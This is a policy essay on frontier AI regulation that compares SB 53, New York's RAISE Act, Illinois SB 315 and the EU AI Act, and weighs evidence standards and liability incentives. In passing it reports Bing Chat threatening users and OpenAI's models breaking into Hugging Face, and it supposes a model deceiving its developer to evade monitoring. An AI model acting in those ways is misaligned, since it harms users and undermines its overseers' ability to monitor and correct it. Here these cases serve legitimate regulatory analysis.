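The argument about how much evidence a rule needs intensified over California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. According to *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the bill would mainly have required developers spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

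In his veto message, Newsom (2024) made three main objections. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It would apply strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. And it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

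Newsom wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for proactive guardrails, though the message is often read as a demand to wait for proof. Mowshowitz finds it hard to reconcile this position with the veto, since Newsom endorsed safety protocols but rejected a bill that required them. In a California State Senate press release, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained that Newsom had criticized it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

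Mowshowitz and Wiener have a point. The objection about small models is a reason to widen the bill, and the objection about basic functions is a reason to narrow it. Only the third objection is about missing evidence, and Newsom did not say what finding would have satisfied him. However, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to produce the analysis he had asked for. A year later he signed the milder SB 53.

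### Should rules wait for evidence?

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers, including Li, published a short proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argue that the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They warn that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.

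Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes a harder line. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he wants governments to keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risks. He has a financial interest in the question, and Fortune (2024) quotes him acknowledging that, as a venture capitalist, he is "clearly" biased. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate (*AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

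*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a reply by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepts that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But it argues that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules now, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues also think the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. They compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and they point out that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 proposal had ties to industry that the proposal did not disclose.

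The tobacco comparison is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the demand for evidence is wrong. It also fits AI imperfectly. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which makes a similar argument to Casper and colleagues, concedes that some leading figures in AI, unlike tobacco executives, openly stress the dangers of their own products. It adds that they may do this to gain influence over regulation.

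The high-bar position is strongest for rules like the one in the worked example, which costs $50 million and may require the wrong thing. Its weakness is that a clean record provides very little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one. If precautions cut the risk to 0.2% a year, that chance rises to 98%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone tell the two levels of risk apart. A government that requires actual disasters as proof will usually not act until one happens. It can ask for test results and near misses instead, but someone has to collect and share them.

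As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, nobody can calibrate a forecast of an event that has never happened, but a decision not to regulate also depends on a guess about how likely the event is. Legislators can avoid naming a probability by asking how much a rule would have to reduce it to justify the rule's cost. If the harm would be $10 billion, a precaution that costs $1 million is worth having if it cuts the chance of that harm by at least 0.01 percentage points, while one that costs $500 million has to cut it by at least 5 points. More expensive rules should therefore require stronger evidence, which is close to what Bommasani and colleagues mean by reserving their high standard for "highly committal" policy.

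The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues support transparency requirements for advanced models, suggest a registry, and want an early warning system that includes testing before release and reports of misuse afterwards. They also propose agreeing in advance on a blueprint for which policy should follow if a particular capability or harm appears. The main disagreement is over timing. Bommasani and colleagues want more research on which models to cover and what developers should disclose, because they see no solid evidence for the existing thresholds based on computing power. Casper and colleagues would use rough thresholds now, because they think the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

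### Do process rules really cost little?

Casper and colleagues' case depends on process rules being cheap. They call the risk of unnecessary registration "practically negligible", which is surely right, because a company that spends $100 million on a model can afford the paperwork. But their fifteen measures also include independent risk assessments, regular monitoring reports, and giving courts the power to compare one developer's safety documents with another's. These would cost more, and Casper and colleagues do not estimate how much. Companies would also face a legal risk, because their safety documents can be used as evidence against them.

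The paper argues that even the heavier measures are affordable, noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to risk assessments and staged releases. This answers the complaint about cost well, but it also weakens the claimed benefit, because requiring an assessment that a developer would have done anyway produces little new evidence. A requirement helps when it makes companies do more than they otherwise would, disclose results they would have kept private, or keep promises they might have dropped.

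The worked example gives a rough idea of what such evidence is worth. A regulator that thinks the $50 million precautions are equally likely to work well or badly gains nothing on average by requiring them without further evidence. If it could learn for certain from a report which was true, it could require the precautions only when they worked, and would gain $15 million on average. The report would therefore be worth up to $15 million, or up to $1.5 million if it had only a one in ten chance of settling the question. Even an inexpensive report can cost more than it is worth if nobody learns from it.

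Newsom's worry about false security also applies here. Legislators who see a thick file of assessments may believe they have dealt with a risk when they have only documented it. Casper and colleagues would guard against this by making the documents public, with redactions, and open to scrutiny in court. They also respond to the fear that process rules lead to stricter ones, arguing that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is fair in principle, but a developer deciding where to invest may still count the prospect of stricter rules as a cost.

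On balance, Casper and colleagues have the better argument for registration, incident reports and the publication of tests that developers already run. The case for compulsory outside assessments is less certain because it depends on whether assessors get enough access to learn something new.

### How 2026 changed the evidence

Some of the sceptics' claims from 2024 are now out of date. That August, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create weapons. In December, Casado described the debate over marginal risk as mostly hypothetical. But in 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A search engine cannot carry out a break-in, so for cyberattacks there is now direct evidence of marginal risk, which Casado and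 Bommasani and colleagues had asked for.

These events also weaken Newsom's objection to size thresholds. Both involved models from leading developers, the kind of company that SB 1047's spending threshold was meant to cover. Small, specialised models may still turn out to be dangerous, but the clearest warnings so far have come from the leading developers' models.

The evidence is still much weaker for biological weapons and for a permanent loss of human control over AI, and neither of the 2026 incidents killed anyone. A regulator can also have proof that a model can break into computers without knowing which precautions would stop it. In the worked example, the harm was equally large whether the regulator was right or wrong, and the rule gained or wasted $30 million depending on how well the precautions worked. The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence of how well precautions work than of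 what models can do.

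## What due diligence does the law require of AI developers?

The law requires much less due diligence of AI developers than the fullest accounts describe. The OECD's February 2026 guidance sets out six steps for a wide range of harms, but it is voluntary. The binding laws for frontier developers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU cover fewer harms, and the state laws leave most safety decisions to the developer.

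### The OECD's six steps

The guidance is for companies that supply inputs such as data or chips, develop or deploy AI systems, or use them. In one of its scenarios, "Company X" makes software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. The software can flag staff who seem tired or often speak negatively about their employer. Company X sells it to Company A, which has a reported record of union busting and uses the results to help decide which suspected union organisers to dismiss.

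The OECD uses this scenario to explain who is responsible for a harm, but it can also illustrate all six steps:

1. Company X adopts a policy on responsible conduct and builds it into its management. For example, it puts a senior manager in charge of due diligence and rewards sales staff for following the policy.
2. It looks for harm that its software does or could do. It consults workers and unions, checks its customers' records, and ranks the risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.
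3. It acts on what it finds. It could remove the feature that flags negative comments, turn away customers who have broken labour law, and press Company A to stop using the software against union organisers.
4. It tracks the results, for instance by checking whether Company A still uses the software to choose whom to dismiss.
5. It tells workers, unions and the public what it found and what it did.
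6. It helps to put right the harm that has already occurred, perhaps by paying part of the compensation for workers who lost their jobs.

How much Company X must do depends on its involvement in the harm. In the OECD's terms, Company A causes the harm and Company X contributes to it, because Company X designed a product that was likely to cause harm, added too few safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. In another example from the guidance, a university obtains the software for a study of productivity and then monitors its own staff without their informed consent. Company X would not have contributed to that harm, because it had no particular reason to expect it.

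The guidance describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement" rather than perfection, so a company may deal with its worst risks first. Campaigners can cite the guidance when they complain about a company under the OECD's wider rules for multinationals, but such a complaint can't lead to a fine.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, calls the guidance useful but disappointing. It objects that the guidance does not list the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment, or single out governments as users and possible misusers of AI. It also wanted the OECD to explain where other AI laws and standards fall short, particularly on consulting affected people and providing remedies.

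The first objection is a little harsh, because the guidance does list high-risk uses, from weapons development to mental health advice, and mentions data centres that drain local water supplies. But these are brief examples, and each company still decides which risks matter most. The last objection identifies a real weakness in the three American laws on frontier AI, none of which requires a developer to consult the people its models might harm or to compensate them afterwards.

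### The binding laws compared

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share a template. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

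The laws address catastrophic risks. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Company X's monitoring software would fall well outside these laws.

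The table gives the main duties as they stand in December 2026.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement scheduled from 2 August 2026 |
| Which developers it covers | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Over 10²⁵ operations, with some exceptions |
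| Safety framework | Public, with a yearly review | Public and "in detail", with a yearly review | Public, with a yearly review | Sent to the EU's AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
| Report on a new model | Public, by the time of release | Same as California | Same as California | Sent to the AI Office before release; public summary only where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
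| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of procedures | Under the Code, independent evaluation of most new frontier models |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office for registration | Attorney General; a state agency for registration | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

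New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed this ban and replaced the Act's main text with process rules close to those in SB 53.

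New York still goes further than California in some respects. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that large developers pay for. The office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could tighten some duties without passing another law.

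Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must post it online, with any redactions and a summary of the findings.

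The auditor will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe, according to a July 2026 comparison of the four regimes by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it closely. State officials are also entitled to see only the redacted report. Even so, an auditor with access to internal records could catch a developer that falsely claims to have run tests, which outsiders can seldom do from published documents.

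### How the EU rules differ

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. The AI Office can also add models below the threshold or exempt models above it. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks regardless of their own policies, but under the state laws a developer's obligation to reduce risk comes mainly from its own framework.

The Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show that it complies by other adequate means. According to METR, the signatories of the safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Signatories of that chapter must consider harmful manipulation as well as the risks that the state laws cover.

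Before a signatory to the Code puts a model on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It should also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Code recommends giving these evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. For its most capable models, the signatory should repeat the independent evaluation at least every six months.

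The Code also requires more than SB 53 after something goes wrong. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must analyse the root cause. SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement" of what happened and a few basic facts.

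The public may learn less from the EU system, because developers send their full documents to officials and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce risk. But EU officials have stronger powers. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine under Article 101 is also higher, at $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

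The Commission could not use these enforcement powers during the first year that the duties applied. METR gives 2 August 2026 as the date the AI Office could begin enforcing the duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but that proposal did not change the date for general-purpose models.

### One model release under SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force, so it best shows what an American developer must do now. Suppose a large developer in California releases a new model on 1 March.

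The developer must already have a safety framework on its website. The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it reviews those safeguards before a release. The law lets the developer set the danger thresholds and choose the safeguards, but the developer must then follow its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework that two separate teams will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and only one does, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million.

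This rule turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. If a developer promises only to "consider appropriate testing," it is much harder to show that it broke its promise. A developer could also run careless tests and still comply with SB 53, as long as its framework did not promise better ones and it described the results honestly.

By 1 March the developer must publish a transparency report. It must include basic information, such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security,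 but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Because the report can appear on the day of release, outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential. They matter because SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to outsiders for purposes other than development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months before it has to publish a transparency report.

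Suppose that on 10 April the developer discovers that the model has deceived it to get around the developer's monitoring. If this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 25 April. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

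Under California's SB 53, deception is the only kind of reportable incident that does not require actual harm. The others are death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of its weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The theft of a frontier model's weights therefore need not be reported if nobody is hurt. These limits became contentious in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

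Finally, suppose that on 1 June the developer drops its promise to use two testing teams. It can make the change first, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, by 1 July. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the law does not define a good one. However, the developer could face a penalty for a materially false or misleading account of how it manages catastrophic risk.

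### Who can check the developer's account?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. But so far the law does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to test models or inspect a developer's offices, and officials rely mainly on what developers submit and what employees tell them. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

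Employees may therefore be the best check on a false report. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them every month on any investigation. METR notes that California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations of SB 53.

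Enforcement is also narrow, because only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and they apply only to large frontier developers. A member of the public who learns that a developer broke its framework can't recover the penalties. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still publish the basic transparency report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

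### What the laws do not require

None of the four regimes requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement's required contents are names, addresses, major owners and contacts, with no information about the model's safety. In the EU, a signatory of the Code must submit its model report before release but does not have to wait for permission.

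SB 53 also requires no outside audit. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved in assessing each new model, but it could truthfully report that they were not involved at all. California enacted two laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to undergo one, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) nonetheless groups the state with Connecticut and Virginia as having an official framework for auditing AI. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and a court may consider such an audit if someone later sues over harm. From 2029, AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

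The state laws also do not set a level of safety that a model must reach before release, or require developers to be able to shut their models down, as SB 1047 would have done. SB 53's opening declarations state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law penalizes only missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and developers' failures to follow their own frameworks, not carelessness as such. Ordinary negligence law may still apply, because all three state laws leave other legal duties in place.

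California may fill some of these gaps. On 18 November 2026, it published recommendations that the state set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of this is law yet. Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect the January after it passes unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed it up, so duties passed in 2027 would normally begin in 2028.

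## What is mandated due diligence worth without other pressures?

Mandated due diligence is worth much less on its own than alongside lawsuits, active enforcement and demanding customers. A law like SB 53 makes developers write things down, but a bad record does a developer little harm unless somebody reads it and can penalize the developer for it. The duty is valuable mainly because it makes other pressures work better, and several of those pressures are weak for frontier AI.

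### How a required record could change behaviour

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* calls the mechanism the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". "Discoverable" refers to discovery, the legal process in which each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's relevant documents.

The law requires a developer to record the risks it found and what it did about them. Courts, regulators and staff can then read the record, and so can the press if the developer has to publish it. If the developer knew of a danger and did little, or did less than its competitors, the record makes this much easier to prove. Expecting this, the developer improves its practice before anyone sues.

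Nine of the paper's fifteen proposed measures require only documents. Two more would open the documents to scrutiny by publishing redacted versions and letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's. Casper and colleagues hope this would start a race to the top, since no developer would want to have the worst documentation in the industry.

Casper and colleagues also argue that without mandated due diligence, a company that writes about its dangers creates evidence against itself that a competitor can avoid by writing nothing. They quote FindLaw, a legal information website, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". Lawyers give this advice to protect their clients, but it means fewer people learn of the flaw.

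### The Ford Pinto case

Casper and colleagues cite the Ford Pinto case as a precedent for companies losing in court over risks they had discussed internally. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. The impact punctured the fuel tank and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured.

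According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could leak at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made it safe in a collision like Grimshaw's. In April 1971 Ford engineers gave senior managers a report (exhibit 125) that recommended postponing protective fuel-tank linings for all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976. The linings cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that figure.

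The judgment supports the 7D effect in one important way, by showing that a rule not yet in force helped to create the evidence that Grimshaw's lawyers used. Ford ran the crash tests partly to see whether the Pinto would meet a proposed federal standard on fuel leaks, and exhibit 125 dealt with the cost of meeting it.

The reports helped win the case by corroborating the main witness, Harley Copp, the former executive in charge of the crash tests. Copp testified that Ford's top managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. The reports did not protect the people in the car, because Ford's managers had seen the test results and approved the Pinto anyway. The $6 million that Ford owed Grimshaw after the verdict was still less than a third of the saving in exhibit 125, although the court noted that Ford might owe punitive damages in other cases too.

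Punitive damages can also discourage companies from testing their products. To win them, Grimshaw had to prove that Ford's managers knew of a probable danger and consciously disregarded it. Under strict liability, Ford could have owed the $2.5 million in compensatory damages even if it had never crash-tested a Pinto, but the punitive damages more than doubled the total. A company's lawyer might conclude that Ford would have owed less if it had not run the tests. A duty to record test results does not remove this incentive unless the law also requires the tests. SB 53 only partly does so, because it holds a developer to the tests promised in its framework but lets the developer choose them.

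### What a record adds to the threat of a lawsuit

Required records can lead a developer to take precautions it would otherwise skip. In the earlier example, $50 million of precautions cut expected harm by $80 million. A developer that could pay for all the harm, but faced only a 50% chance of a successful suit, would save $40 million in damages by taking the precautions, so it would skip them. If required records helped victims trace the harm and prove carelessness, raising that chance to 90%, the precautions would save the developer $72 million and it would take them.

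Suppose the developer has only $3 billion in assets. The precautions would then save it at most $24 million, even if victims always sued and always won, so no record could make them worth buying. If courts refuse to hold developers responsible for what their users do, the precautions save nothing, with or without a record. Records can solve a problem of proof, but they can't increase a company's assets or create a legal claim. The 90% figure is also invented, and it is unclear how much documents would raise the chance of winning an AI case.

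### Removing the pressures one at a time

Records probably help lawsuits more than they help other pressures, because a victim's lawyer has a financial reason to read them closely. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves existing legal claims in place. It exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and reports by protected staff from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't use that law to get the state's copies, but a plaintiff could still demand the developer's own copies in discovery. However, developers have to keep the text they redact from published documents for only five years, and some harms may take longer to appear.

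If there were no lawsuits, the Attorney General could still enforce SB 53. If the Attorney General also did nothing, a developer could publish an excellent framework and ignore it without paying a penalty under the Act. Most large developers would probably keep publishing frameworks, because they did so before the law required it. The Legislature acknowledged this voluntary reporting in the Act's opening findings, but complained that not all of it was consistent or sufficient. Without enforcement, the duty would do little to improve reporting by the developers that fall short, and would add even less for those that already report well.

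Customers push developers hardest on harms that would affect the customers themselves. A bank that buys an AI model cares whether it leaks account details, and might well compare two developers' reports before choosing. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a virus, and SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic dangers like this one. Governments have more reason to ask for good safety records when they buy AI, because they pay much of the cost of a catastrophe. Competition can discourage careful testing, since some customers will go elsewhere if a developer spends two more months on it.

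Insurers would find due diligence records useful because they need to know how careful a client is before setting a premium. But an insurer that covers $500 million of a $10 billion harm bears only a twentieth of the loss, and will press for precautions in proportion to that share. Liability insurance also pays only what the client owes, so where victims can't sue successfully, the insurer has almost nothing to lose and little reason to examine the records.

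Much the same is true of investors. A bad record hurts shareholders if it leads to damages, bans or lost sales. If none of these is likely, they may prefer the faster developer. A pension fund with shares across the whole economy would lose more from a catastrophe, which would also damage its other holdings, but it may own too little of any one developer to change its decisions.

Staff may object to a dangerous release even when nobody outside the company would penalize it. Copp said that Ford had forced him into early retirement for speaking out on safety, while Ford blamed his absences and poor work. Under SB 53, an employee with safety responsibilities could win a similar dispute more easily. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

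The California Legislature also required large developers to share reports from their anonymous internal channel with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. This should make it harder for a director to claim ignorance later. Grimshaw's lawyers had to rely on testimony and inference to establish what Ford's managers knew.

Staff pressure has limits too. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Many employees also own company shares, so a delayed release may cost them money.

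### What the duty still does

Supporters could point to four benefits that might remain even if all these pressures were weak. The most convincing is that reports can inform later rules, because legislators can learn from them without punishing whoever wrote them. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services and its Attorney General must each produce a yearly anonymised report on the incidents and staff complaints they have reviewed. The Department of Technology must also advise every year on whether the Act's definitions still fit the technology. Until these reports appear, the benefit is only a reasonable expectation. It also depends on honest reporting, which is less certain if nobody enforces the law.

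A duty might also make someone inside the company responsible for the risk. Whoever prepares the required framework can use the law to argue for staff and time. This is plausible, but SB 53 does not require a developer to name a responsible person, and the Pinto case is discouraging. Ford had a clear chain of approval from engineers through their supervisors up to Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president. The crash test results went up the same chain, and Ford still sold the car.

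Mandated due diligence might also stop penalising candour. If every developer must record its risks, an honest one is no longer alone in having a damaging file. The argument makes sense, but SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments and has no provision on internal emails, where the frankest warnings often are. It excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using a candid document in court. A developer worried about this can still play down an alarming result by calling it an area for further study.

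The remaining benefit is that the Attorney General can now sue a developer for not following its own framework. This is the only one of the four benefits already established, at least on paper, but it is worth nothing if the Attorney General never sues.

### Thirteen minutes of revenue

Enforcement also needs penalties large enough to matter. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that the company gave investors the same figure. This revenue is about $75,000 a minute. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to earn the amount of each maximum penalty.

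| Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $10 billion a quarter |
|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| New York and Illinois: $3 million for each later violation | 40 minutes |
| An earlier draft of SB 53: $10 million | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| EU AI Act: 3% of annual turnover | 11 days |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes legislators made for opponents of the bill. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

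A penalty is better compared with what the developer saves by breaking the rule than with its revenue. If a transparency report costs $100,000 of staff time, a $1 million penalty is a good reason to publish it if the chance of being penalized is above 10%. The same penalty would not persuade a developer to take $50 million of precautions promised in its framework, even if the Attorney General caught every breach. SB 53's penalties are therefore about right for deterring missed paperwork but far too small to make developers keep expensive promises.

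A developer could face more than $1 million in penalties, because the limit applies to each violation and the Act does not say how to count them. If a developer skipped promised tests on ten models and then misdescribed the testing of each one, the Attorney General might claim twenty violations and $20 million. But it would take fifty violations, each penalized at the maximum, to cancel out a saving of $50 million, and the actual penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

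False statements carry other legal risks. The FTC can act against deceptive claims to consumers, and investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, if they lost money as a result. The risk of investor suits is greatest for listed companies. OpenAI has reportedly put off any listing until 2027, but US securities fraud law also covers private sales of shares, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 1% fall in that valuation would be $12.5 billion, far more than SB 53's penalties.

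Securities law gives a developer a strong reason not to lie in its safety documents, but a much weaker reason to be safe. It is meant to protect investors from deception, so a developer that openly admits to poor safeguards has little to fear from it. Like SB 53, securities law may also encourage vague statements.

Large punitive damages could make up for small penalties, as they did in the Pinto case. Ford complained that the $3.5 million punitive award was far more than the federal maximum of $800,000 for a related series of safety violations. The California Court of Appeal held instead that the penalties were so inadequate as deterrents that punitive damages had to be larger. The award was only about 0.36% of Ford's profit for 1976, or a day and a third's worth (the judgment's figure of 0.03% is an arithmetical error).

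A court might award less today. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court told judges to compare punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar misconduct when they decide whether an award is unconstitutionally large. A developer could cite SB 53's $1 million limit to argue for lower punitive damages, so a weak penalty might even reduce the pressure from lawsuits.

### When proof of diligence becomes a shield

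Records can protect a developer in court as well as expose it. This is partly fair, since a developer that tested carefully should do better than one that didn't. But judges and juries may mistake complete records for adequate care. Comparing developers with one another does not always prevent this mistake. Ford wanted the jury to consider how closely the Pinto matched the usual practice of American carmakers. If every AI developer tests badly, the same kind of comparison will make bad testing look normal.

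*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making the protection explicit. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers, and developers could choose whether to join. Those that met a "heightened standard of care" would be protected from tort suits (claims for damages over wrongful harm) when the harm came from customers misusing their models. They could still be sued under civil rights and consumer protection law.

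There is a good case for this. Ball argues that a central regulator would probably adapt too slowly, while several private bodies could try out different standards and ways of checking compliance. The certifiers could examine a whole company, including its internal processes and unreleased models, whereas many existing rules apply only to models above a computing threshold. They could also help developers share safety information that competition law might stop them from exchanging directly. Developers must also meet a higher standard to earn the protection, so the public gets something in return.

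The worked example suggests which developers would join. Suppose all the harm comes from misuse, the developer can pay for it in full, and a certificate requires the same $50 million of precautions. The table gives the developer's expected costs, excluding the certifier's fee.

| Chance that victims sue | No precautions | Precautions without a certificate | Precautions with a certificate | Cheapest choice |
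|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $40 million | $58 million | $50 million | No precautions |
| 55% | $55 million | $61 million | $50 million | Certificate |
| 100% | $100 million | $70 million | $50 million | Certificate |

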